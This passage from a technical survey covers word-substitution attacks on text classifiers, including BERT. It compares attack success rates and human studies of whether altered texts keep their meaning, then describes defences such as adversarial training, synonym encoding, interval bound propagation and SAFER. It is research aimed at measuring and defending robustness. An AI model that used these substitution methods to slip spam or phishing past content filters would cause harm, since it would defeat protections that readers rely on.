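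The next table lists the main entailment results of four general attacks. All but Zhang's white-box version are score-based. Jin's success rates are calculated from accuracy before and after the attack. The MultiNLI rows use test pairs from the same genres as the training data.

| Attack | Dataset | Victim model | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot (genetic) | SNLI | Network on summed word vectors | 83% | 70% | 23% |
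| Zhang (sampling, black-box) | SNLI | BiDAF | 81.1% | 86.6% | not reported |
| Zhang (sampling, white-box) | SNLI | BiDAF | 81.1% | 88.6% | not reported |
| Zang (HowNet, swarm) | SNLI | Bidirectional LSTM | 84.4% | 73.4% | 11.7% |
| Zang (HowNet, swarm) | SNLI | BERT | 89.6% | 78.9% | 11.7% |
| Jin (TextFooler) | SNLI | InferSent | 84.3% | 95.8% | 18.0% |
| Jin (TextFooler) | SNLI | ESIM | 86.5% | 94.1% | 18.1% |
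| Jin (TextFooler) | SNLI | BERT | 89.4% | 95.5% | 18.5% |
| Jin (TextFooler) | MultiNLI | InferSent | 70.9% | 90.6% | 13.8% |
| Jin (TextFooler) | MultiNLI | ESIM | 77.6% | 90.1% | 14.5% |
| Jin (TextFooler) | MultiNLI | BERT | 85.1% | 88.7% | 15.2% |

BERT gave almost no protection. TextFooler succeeded against it about as often as against the two older models. The swarm search succeeded more often against BERT than against the LSTM, even though BERT was more accurate.

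The attacks can't be ranked from these rows because they have different goals and limits. Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it turned "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, while TextFooler can aim for any wrong label. Zang and colleagues discarded texts with more than 25% of the words changed, and TextFooler has no such cap.

Results for Alzantot's genetic attack on SNLI show how much these choices matter. The attack succeeded on 70% of pairs in the original paper and on 76.8% in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Against BERT, Zang and colleagues measured a success rate of 44.3%, or 62.9% after they loosened the attack's limits on word distance and fluency. In the BERT-Attack paper, Li and colleagues report that the genetic attack reduced a BERT model's accuracy to 14.7%. If that model's clean accuracy was the 89.4% listed for the other attacks,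 the success rate was about 84%, almost twice the 44.3% that Zang and colleagues measured.

Li and colleagues also attacked premises and hypotheses separately. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy under attack and the share of words changed in the attacked sentence.

| Dataset and sentence | Average words | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hypothesis | 8 | 4.0%; 18.5% | 7.4%; 12.4% |
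| SNLI, premise | 18 | 20.8%; 33.4% | 16.1%; 9.3% |
| MultiNLI, hypothesis | 11 | 9.6%; 15.2% | 7.9%; 8.8% |
| MultiNLI, premise | 21 | 25.3%; 26.5% | 11.9%; 7.9% |

The premise was the harder target for both attacks. TextFooler succeeded less often when it changed about six words in an average SNLI premise than when it changed one or two in the hypothesis. This is probably because a premise contains many details that are missing from the hypothesis, and changing them has little effect on the answer. Nearly every word in a hypothesis is part of what the premise must support.

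### When the model's new answer is right

Because each word of the hypothesis matters so much, general attacks sometimes make Glockner-style changes by accident and then count the model's correct response as an error. Zhang's sampling attack is especially prone to this because it does not require a new word to resemble the old one. In one published example, the premise describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the hypothesis says he has a device near his mouth. The black-box version of the attack changed "mouth" to "car", and the white-box version changed it to "home". Both times, the victim model, BiDAF, correctly switched from "entailment" to "neutral".

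Their other published case is doubtful too. The premise mentions refuse carts on a beach. The hypothesis originally placed "empty trash cans" there, and the attack changed this phrase to "the trash cans". BiDAF switched from "contradiction" to "entailment", which is reasonable once "empty" is gone. Zhang and colleagues concede that unrestricted swaps of names, objects and verbs harm attacks on entailment, and they suggest limiting the distance between word vectors. That would block "car" for "mouth", but probably not all pairs like "breakfast" and "dinner", which stay close even after counter-fitting.

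Fluency scores don't detect the problem. The white-box version's texts had the lowest perplexity on SNLI, at 332, compared with 834 for the genetic attack. But three volunteers who ranked 20 examples for fluency placed the white-box texts last on average, slightly behind the genetic attack's. A perfectly fluent text can also have a different correct label from the original.

Transfer results fit the suspicion that some altered pairs are invalid. Jin and colleagues took examples that had fooled one model and tested two others on them. The other models still classified 75% to 90% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, but only 49% to 68% of the altered SNLI pairs. As with Maheshwary's label-only attack, part of this apparent transfer may come from pairs whose correct label changed, but shared weaknesses, such as relying on word overlap, could produce the same pattern.

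Few studies have had people check the altered pairs. Alzantot and Zang had people judge only sentiment examples, and Zhang's volunteers judged entailment examples only for fluency. Jin and colleagues asked two judges to label 100 SNLI examples that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, mixed with the originals. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions matched in 85% of cases, compared with 92% for film reviews. Some of the mismatches are noise, since people don't fully agree on unaltered SNLI pairs either. Even if every mismatch came from a changed meaning, most of TextFooler's successes on SNLI would still be real errors by BERT.

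## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

One film review praises its makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a BERT classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives this as an example of a changed meaning. The attack would usually be counted as a success, even though "negative" is a reasonable label for the new text.

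The central objection to word-level attacks is that the altered text may not keep its meaning. If a substitution changes the right answer, the model may be correct to change its own, and the attack has failed. Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving meaning, grammar and the labels people assign. An attack program can check the model's answer exactly, but it has to estimate these properties automatically because asking people is inefficient and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out.

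### What the checks measure

An attack can damage a text's meaning, grammar or naturalness separately. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. Changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" preserves both, but a reader would suspect that someone had tampered with the line.

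Keeping a text's meaning is different from keeping its correct label. If a classifier has to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In a sentiment task, a substitution often changes the meaning but keeps the correct label, as when "pie" becomes "cheese".

| Check | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score from a sentence encoder | Whether the two texts have similar vectors | Changes of meaning that barely move the vector |
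| Grammar checker | Whether the text breaks a listed rule | Changes of meaning, and errors that no rule covers |
| Labels from human readers | Whether the right answer stayed the same | Garbled wording and altered facts that don't affect the label |
| Human ratings of naturalness | Whether readers would suspect a change | Fluent texts whose meaning has changed |

The wording of the question also affects how judges answer. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. They therefore asked judges whether the changes preserve the meaning.

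### Why a sentence encoder accepts antonyms

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example in which the filter makes the mistake. Given the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side" and the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down", an entailment model answered "entailment" with a probability of 99.8%. After an attack changed the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", the model correctly answered "contradiction" with a probability of 99.9%.

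The Universal Sentence Encoder gave the original and altered texts a cosine similarity of 0.93, which is an angle of about 22 degrees. TextFooler's limit is about 29 degrees, so an attack that relied on this filter would have counted the entailment model's answer as an error.

A simplified encoder shows why the score stays high. Suppose it adds up the word vectors of a sentence, all of length one, and that different words in the sentence have vectors at right angles. The two hypotheses share three of their five words. "Men" and "women" occur in similar contexts, as do "sitting" and "standing", so suppose each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8. Then:

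> similarity = (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.92

In a 20-word sentence, the same two swaps would give a score of (18 + 1.6) / 20 = 0.98. Real encoders are more complex than this calculation, but Morris also notes that one swap affects the score less in longer texts.

TextFooler and BAE try to limit this effect by comparing only the 15 words around each swap. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee tested this filter on AG News texts by replacing one to ten words per text with synonyms, antonyms or random words. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set their minimum at around 0.85 or lower.

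BERTScore, the similarity measure in GBDA, may be a worse filter than the sentence encoder. Morris searched for texts that still passed each filter after at least three words were replaced with antonyms, and compared the number found with the number of successful attacks by an ordinary synonym method under the same filter. The sentence encoder separated the two kinds of text better than BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and model. However, BERTScore was better at telling paraphrases from other pairs on two sets of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap.

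### How many of the substitutes are synonyms

An encoder's failure to catch antonyms matters more because most of the candidate words are poor. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 AG News texts with which PWWS had fooled BERT. A program determined the sense of each replaced word in its sentence and looked up that sense in WordNet. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and 3.8% were different forms of the same word. In one text, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and "blood" became "lineage" in a passage about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood. The program must have misjudged some senses, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the wrong-sense replacements outnumber the others by a wide margin.

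They also classified the top 30 candidate replacements from three other sources for words that TextFooler had changed. The table gives the average number of candidates of each kind.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Form of the same word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
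| BERT, word left in place | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee treat nearly all the words in the last column as invalid. This is too strict for some tasks, because a word that is not a synonym can still leave the correct label unchanged. Nobody rated those words. The counts show that these attacks rarely substitute synonyms, but they don't measure how often the correct label changes.

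The distance between word vectors filters out some kinds of bad substitution better than the sentence encoder does. Chiang and Lee measured how well it separates synonyms with the right sense from each kind of bad candidate, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms with the wrong sense. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, so a stricter distance limit favours swaps such as "vote" to "voted" over real synonyms.

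### Whether people still give the right label

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger human study than those in the attack papers. The researchers showed 378 adults more than 3,000 reviews of at most 50 words, some original and some altered by nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Two of the attacks, FGA and IGA, are later versions of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Participants labelled each text, said whether they thought a computer had altered it, and rated from 1 to 4 how well some of the altered texts preserved the original's meaning.

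| Attack | Right label | Suspected as altered | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| HowNet with particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov's greedy attack | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
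| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |

Participants mislabelled 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for a drop in accuracy of about 17 percentage points. The drop varied widely between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, participants did little better than the 50% they would get by guessing. For the last four attacks in the table, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

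The source of the candidate words seems to explain much of this pattern. At least three of the last four attacks choose words using counter-fitted vectors, which keep antonyms apart. The three attacks that use masked language models did worse, although their papers describe choosing words that fit the context as an improvement.

BAE's result is far below the 84–85% that three annotators gave its replacement mode in the original paper. Dyrmishi and colleagues used the TextAttack version, which may lack the original's antonym filter. Chiang and Lee also studied texts produced with TextAttack, and the only filter for meaning they list for BAE is a sentence encoder.

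Readers are more likely to give an altered text the correct label when it is a long review. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) compared four automated attacks on 170 IMDB reviews with attacks that 43 crowd workers made by hand on the same reviews. The workers replaced single words, and could see how much each word mattered to a RoBERTa classifier and what it predicted after every attempt. They had to preserve meaning and grammar and make at least 15 attempts per review. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

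The table's third column is the product of the first two and estimates how often an attack both fooled the model and kept the sentiment. The last column gives the average number of queries per such text.

| Who chose the words | Fooled RoBERTa | Kept the sentiment | Both | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
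| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| BAE, replacement only | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| HowNet with particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

The estimates are somewhat generous because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating. Even so, most of TextFooler's successful attacks on these reviews preserved the correct label. In one review, it changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and RoBERTa switched its prediction to positive. Raters still gave the review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it made the reviewer's opinion clear. In a one-sentence review, the same swap could have changed the correct label.

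The crowd workers kept the sentiment less well than the algorithms did, perhaps because the display directed them to the words that expressed it. They needed very few queries, although the count omits those used to compute each word's importance. When Mozes and colleagues dropped the rules about meaning and grammar in a practice task, the workers succeeded 86% of the time. Following the rules was therefore hard even for people, but TextFooler's results show that a higher success rate than the workers achieved under the rules is possible.

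An attack's strength also affects whether people still agree with the original label, so *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) compared six sentiment attacks at matched levels of classifier accuracy instead of letting each run to its limit. On short Yelp reviews, the attacks were tuned to cut an LSTM's accuracy from 97% to between 72% and 78%. TextFooler's texts had an encoder similarity to the originals of 0.84, compared with 0.38 for HotFlip and −0.08 for an attack by Tsai and colleagues. The other three attacks changed word vectors directly and tended to produce incoherent text.

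Crowd workers then judged 50 texts for each of the three best attacks at two strengths. They rated the paraphrases of short Yelp reviews as poor for every attack except TextFooler. HotFlip's paraphrases had scored well on BLEU, an automatic measure of word overlap, so BLEU is evidently a poor measure of whether meaning is preserved. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment itself. For HotFlip and TextFooler, though, agreement with the original sentiment rose as the attacks became stronger, which does not fit a simple trade-off between attack strength and preserved meaning.

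The same study supports the earlier suspicion that invalid examples inflate transfer results. Of the three attacks, Tsai's preserved content worst, and the texts it built to fool other models were the most likely to fool BERT as well. TextFooler preserved content best and transferred worst. Xu and colleagues attribute TextFooler's poor transfer to its moving each text only just across one model's decision boundary. The two explanations could both be true.

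Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed fail to preserve meaning. They combined human ratings of single substitutions with a probabilistic analysis, in which small error rates add up quickly. For example, TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News text. If each swap independently had a 70% chance of preserving the meaning, all nine would do so only 4% of the time. A text with a swap that changes the meaning can still have the right label, so the estimate is compatible with the much higher rates of correct labels in the other studies.

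Newer attacks have the same problem. In the 2026 *LBA* experiments, volunteers and GPT-4o often misjudged the sentiment of short film reviews that label-only attacks had altered.

### Whether people notice the changes

Readers can often tell that a program has altered a text. Morris and colleagues mixed short film reviews with versions that TextFooler had altered. Judges classified 57% of the altered versions and 19% of the originals as computer-altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues found similar rates, 61.5% and 21.4%, with different participants and a different victim model.

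Participants in the larger study also identified 52% of the replaced words when they knew how many an attack had replaced. They suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 26% of those they rated "very clear", barely more than the rate for originals.

The overall suspicion rate may be higher than it would be for typical attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across perturbation rates of up to 40%, while many attacks usually change far fewer words, and suspicion rose with the number of changes. The share of correct labels did not depend on the number of changes, so the sampling matters less for that result.

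Changes are less disruptive in long reviews. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, among IMDB reviews that kept their sentiment, TextFooler's changes lowered the average naturalness rating by 0.67 points on a five-point scale, and the crowd workers' changes lowered it by 0.50. The genetic attack's texts scored slightly higher than the originals. Most differences between the attacks were not statistically significant.

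Grammar is harder to assess because human readers and grammar checkers give different results. When participants saw the original and altered texts side by side, they reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of cases. The checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs into incorrect forms in each of 1,039 correct news texts, LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per text.

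Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors don't make a text more suspicious, but they may have read one of their tables backwards. The questionnaire asked whether a text "respects grammar rules". If "no" in the table means that the text breaks those rules, participants suspected 73% of the ungrammatical texts and 45% of the grammatical ones. The same reversal would explain why the CLARE attack seems to have the most errors when people see its texts alone but adds the fewest when they also see the originals.

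### TextFooler with stricter limits

If the filters accept too many bad swaps, one remedy is to tighten them until people agree that the texts keep their meaning. Morris and colleagues first had crowd workers rate 100 successful examples from each attack on each dataset, with ten ratings per example. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree" that the changes preserve the meaning, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. In one example, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick".

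The researchers then used human ratings to set new limits. Workers judged whether swapping pairs of words would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and the researchers raised the minimum cosine similarity between word vectors from 0.5 to 0.9 as a result. With that limit in place, workers rated texts produced at five different sentence-similarity limits, and the researchers chose 0.98. The new version, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search but applies these limits and rejects any swap that adds an error LanguageTool can detect.

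The table shows success rates against BERT. The last three rows remove one limit from the tightened attack at a time.

| Version | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Without the word-vector limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
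| Without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

Under the new limits, the success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, while the average meaning rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR. Judges' accuracy at telling altered MR reviews from originals dropped from 69.2% to 58.8%. The limits affected the success rate far more than the search method did. On MR, replacing TextFooler's search with the genetic algorithm raised the success rate by only 1.4 points under the new limits and 3.9 under the old ones.

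On ten randomly chosen MR reviews, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once. Among the eight successes that TFAdjusted's limits removed, one had changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and another had changed a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one. But the limits also blocked the change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems close enough in meaning to count.

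The low success rates do not precisely measure how often BERT is vulnerable. Berger and colleagues found that many words have no permitted substitute at a minimum word similarity of 0.9, so the attack cannot try many valid swaps. The human ratings used to set the limits are also noisy. On average, only about half of the ten judges chose the most common answer for an example.

The limits also let some errors through. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often succeeded by changing word endings, for example turning "Recall Vote" into "Recall Voted" and "oil market" into "oil marketed". The strict word-vector limit favours such swaps, and LanguageTool misses many of them. Morris and colleagues report no new grammatical errors in the attack's texts, but they counted only errors that LanguageTool detected.

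### What the attacks can still show

Some valid examples survive even strict limits. TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive, although the reviewer's advice is just as clear. Morris also reports that the synonym attack succeeded against the filter over twice as often as the antonym attack, and infers that most published examples may be real errors by the victim model. This inference is weaker, because few words have antonyms in WordNet and antonyms are only one kind of bad swap. The surviving examples show that trained classifiers make mistakes on harmless rewordings, but they don't support the claim that such rewordings fool BERT 90% of the time.

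Another reply is that a real attacker may not need natural text. Morris and colleagues mention people who distribute illegal PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the document and don't mind as long as the content is intact. Kuleshov and colleagues dropped their fluency rule for spam because so much of it is malformed anyway. Fake news and phishing e-mails, however, have to convince a person after passing the filter. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the system under threat and justify their criteria for that system. This reply supports counting clumsy texts as successes where readers tolerate them, but not texts whose meaning has changed. A threat that readers no longer recognize as a threat is useless to the attacker even if it passes the filter.

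Unnatural texts can also help researchers understand or improve a model. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, considers invalid words and syntactic errors acceptable only when the aim is to make the model more robust. If "oil marketed" changes the predicted topic of a news item, the classifier depends on a word ending that a reader would ignore. That is useful to know even if no attacker would write the phrase. But a changed prediction again reveals a flaw only if the correct label stayed the same. If the model changes its label when "riveting" becomes "baffling", it has correctly responded to the change in sentiment.

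## Defences and how far they hold

In the toy case, no attack could succeed if the classifier labelled all eight texts "positive". Most defences are meant to produce this result, either by training the model differently or by changing the text before it reaches the model. Others leave the model unchanged and are meant to detect altered texts. A defence works only if the attacks depend on what it removes, so a successful defence also gives information about the attacks.

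### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data with their original labels, which assumes the labels are still right. The main obstacle is the amount of computation the search takes. TextFooler makes about 1,134 queries to BERT to attack an average IMDB review, so attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million queries, compared with 25,000 runs of the model in an ordinary round of training. The attack also has to start again as the model changes, since old examples may no longer fool it.

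A version that takes less computation is to attack some of the training texts once and then retrain the model, as Lei and colleagues did. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang and colleagues used PWWS to alter 10% of each training set. Retraining this way raised a CNN's accuracy under a new PWWS attack from 4.4% to 5.3% on IMDB and from 37.5% to 52.0% on AG News.

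The retrained AG News model correctly classified 86.5% of the texts that PWWS had altered to fool the ordinary CNN, but a new search found many others that it misclassified. Testing a defence only on stored examples can therefore make it look far stronger than it is.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, made the search for adversarial synonym swaps fast enough to repeat throughout training. They use HotFlip's gradient estimate, which needs one backward pass instead of a query for every swap, but consider only replacements that are close neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. The attack is about 20 times faster than earlier synonym attacks and about as effective.

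Their defence, ATFL, attacks the current version of the model during training and minimises:

> ½ × loss on the original text + ½ × loss on the altered text + ½ × distance between the model's outputs for the two texts

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) tested ATFL against the particle swarm attack. On IMDB, ATFL raised a CNN's accuracy under attack from 1.4% to 64.7% but lowered its clean accuracy from 89.7% to 85.0%. Earlier adversarial training thus gave weak results in large part because its examples were too few and outdated.

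### One code for each group of synonyms

Wang and colleagues' own defence, the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), replaces every word with a code before the model reads the text. If "great" and "fine" share a code, swapping them leaves the model's input unchanged. SEM assigns the codes as follows:

1. It sorts the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word.
2. For each word without a code, it finds up to ten counter-fitted neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5.
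3. If any neighbour already has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code.
4. It gives the same code to any neighbours that still lack one.

Codes can spread along a chain of neighbouring words. Suppose "picture" is a neighbour of both "film" and "photograph", which are not neighbours of each other. "Picture" gets its code from "film", and "photograph" may later get the same code from "picture". If it does, the model cannot distinguish "film" from "photograph".

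Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculated what would happen if a defence grouped together all words linked by a chain of synonyms. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 would fall into a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) probably avoids this because it gives frequent words such as "good" and "bad" their own codes early. But the chain between them must then break somewhere, and an attack can still swap the words on either side of the break.

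The table gives percentage accuracy on IMDB before and after a PWWS attack. All methods use synonyms from the same counter-fitted vectors. IBP is the certified defence by Jia and colleagues, described below.

| Model | Normal training | Adversarial training | IBP | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.7 → 4.4 | 89.1 → 5.3 | 78.6 → 72.5 | 86.8 → 71.1 |
| LSTM | 87.3 → 2.2 | 89.6 → 3.6 | 79.5 → 70.0 | 86.8 → 77.3 |
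| BERT | 92.3 → 40.7 | 92.5 → 52.2 | not tested | 89.5 → 89.3 |

SEM lowers clean accuracy only slightly and stops nearly every attack on BERT. Drawing synonyms from the same source for the attack and the defence makes the comparison fairer, but it also favours SEM, which merges the kind of words that the attack swaps.

Synonym encoding gives similar words the same code, which reduces unwarranted changes of answer but can also remove distinctions the model needs. To test how much this loss matters, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG News texts with arbitrary words. A CNN's accuracy fell by only 2.4%, and they concluded that the concern was minor. This is weak evidence for other tasks, because a news item usually contains many clues to its topic, whereas a single word can decide the answer in textual entailment. If "breakfast" and "dinner" shared a code, the model could not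 recognise that a premise about one contradicted a hypothesis about the other.

### Bounding every substitution at once

Failed attacks cannot prove that a model is robust, since a better search might succeed. Testing every permitted version of a text is also impossible, because the median IMDB review has 10³¹ of them under the word lists that Jia and colleagues use. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), instead calculates a range that must contain the model's output for every version.

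For each word, interval bound propagation (IBP) finds the lowest and highest value of each vector coordinate among the word and its substitutes. It then uses these ranges to calculate a range for each part of the network. If the final range lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, no permitted combination of swaps can change the label.

Suppose a small network adds the vectors of two words to get (s₁, s₂). The first word is "charming" (0.7, 0.2) or "quaint" (0.3, 0.4), and the second is "great" (0.8, 0.1) or "fine" (0.6, 0.3). The network predicts "positive" if its score is above zero.

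| Quantity | Range from IBP | Range over the four real texts |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| s₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| h₁ = max(0, s₁ − s₂) | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| h₂ = max(0, s₁ + s₂ − 1) | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.3 | 0.1 to 2.1 | 0.5 to 1.7 |

IBP's lower bound on the score is 0.1, so the text is certified. The range for h₂ is too wide because IBP combines the lowest s₁, from "quaint" and "fine", with the lowest s₂, from "charming" and "great", and no real text has both. If the last line subtracted 0.5 instead of 0.3, the lower bound would be −0.1 and IBP could not certify the text, although the worst real text would still score 0.3.

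Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes such wide ranges for ordinary models that it certifies almost nothing. Jia and colleagues train the model to minimise a mix of its normal loss and the upper bound on its worst-case loss, starting with narrow ranges and widening them gradually. The network also learns to rearrange the word vectors so that a word's substitutes fit into a smaller box. Without that step, a CNN's certified accuracy, the share of test texts that it provably classifies correctly under every permitted substitution, never exceeded 52.2%.

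With the full method, a CNN had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and a clean accuracy of 81% on IMDB, compared with a clean accuracy of 89% after normal training. On SNLI, where the attacker could change only the hypothesis, a model that sums word vectors had a certified accuracy of 72.7% and a clean accuracy of 79%, down from 83%.

The genetic attack lowered the IMDB model's accuracy to 75.0%, less than one point above its certified accuracy, so a better search using the same word lists could lower it only slightly further. A model trained on random substitutions had 35.2% accuracy under attack but 0.3% certified accuracy, so its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

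Robust training also changed how the attack succeeded. The genetic attack needed many swaps for some of its successes against the normally trained CNN, including one that changed 15 words, but against the robust CNN it usually either succeeded with a couple of swaps or failed. Much of the attack's strength against ordinary models thus comes from combining many small effects.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) scales poorly to deep networks. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), IBP's ranges grow exponentially with depth and become useless for BERT.

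### Random substitutions and voting

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, present a defence that works with any model. It replaces some words with random synonyms during training and again before each prediction. Under a PWWS attack on IMDB, their CNN was 81.2% accurate, compared with 13.5% for a normal CNN and 10.5% for one trained adversarially. Its accuracy on unattacked text stayed at about 88%.

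Some of that gain may arise because the same text can receive a different score each time, which makes it hard for the attacker to tell which swap helped. An attacker who knew about the defence could submit each text several times and average the scores.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses random substitution to guarantee a limit on the effect of an attacker's word changes. It creates many random versions of a text by replacing each word with one drawn from a set of up to 100 words connected to it through chains of synonyms. It then classifies each version and returns the most common label. If an attacker replaces "great" with "fine", the sets for the two words overlap heavily, so the random versions change little and the vote can shift only slightly.

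Let oᵢ be the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its synonyms, as a share of the set's size. If the attacker may change every word, the vote share of any label can move by at most:

> q = 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)

An attacker could lower the correct label's share of the votes by up to q and raise the runner-up's by as much, so SAFER certifies the text if the correct label leads by more than 2q. If only two words have synonyms, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, q is 0.145 and a vote of 65% to 35% is enough. If 20 words each have an overlap of 0.97, q rises to 0.456, and with two labels the correct one needs almost 96% of the votes. Since SAFER estimates the shares from a sample, its guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

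Larger sets overlap more but distort the text more. The table shows the effect for a CNN on IMDB.

| Maximum set size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Ye and colleagues also compared SAFER with Jia and colleagues' method on the same task, in which the attacker could change every word. With a CNN, Jia's method certified 79.7% of IMDB reviews, slightly fewer than SAFER. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9% and Jia's method 14.0%, so neither gives much protection there. SAFER's main advantage is that it needs only the model's outputs. With BERT, it certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews.

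The later *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that SAFER had to give up clean accuracy, which fell from 96% to 82%, to become somewhat more robust. The highest certified accuracy in that study was 76.45% on IMDB, for the paper's own method, compared with the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues had reported for SAFER. The studies probably permit different substitutions, so their certified accuracies aren't directly comparable.

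### S-GBT and the problem of what to count

S-GBT tries to make a model's output change slowly and smoothly. During training, it penalises upper bounds on the model's slopes (how fast the output changes with each input coordinate) and on its curvature (how fast the slopes change). An earlier method, GBM, penalises only the slopes. If a substitution shifts the input by δ, the paper's guarantee is:

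> change in output ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

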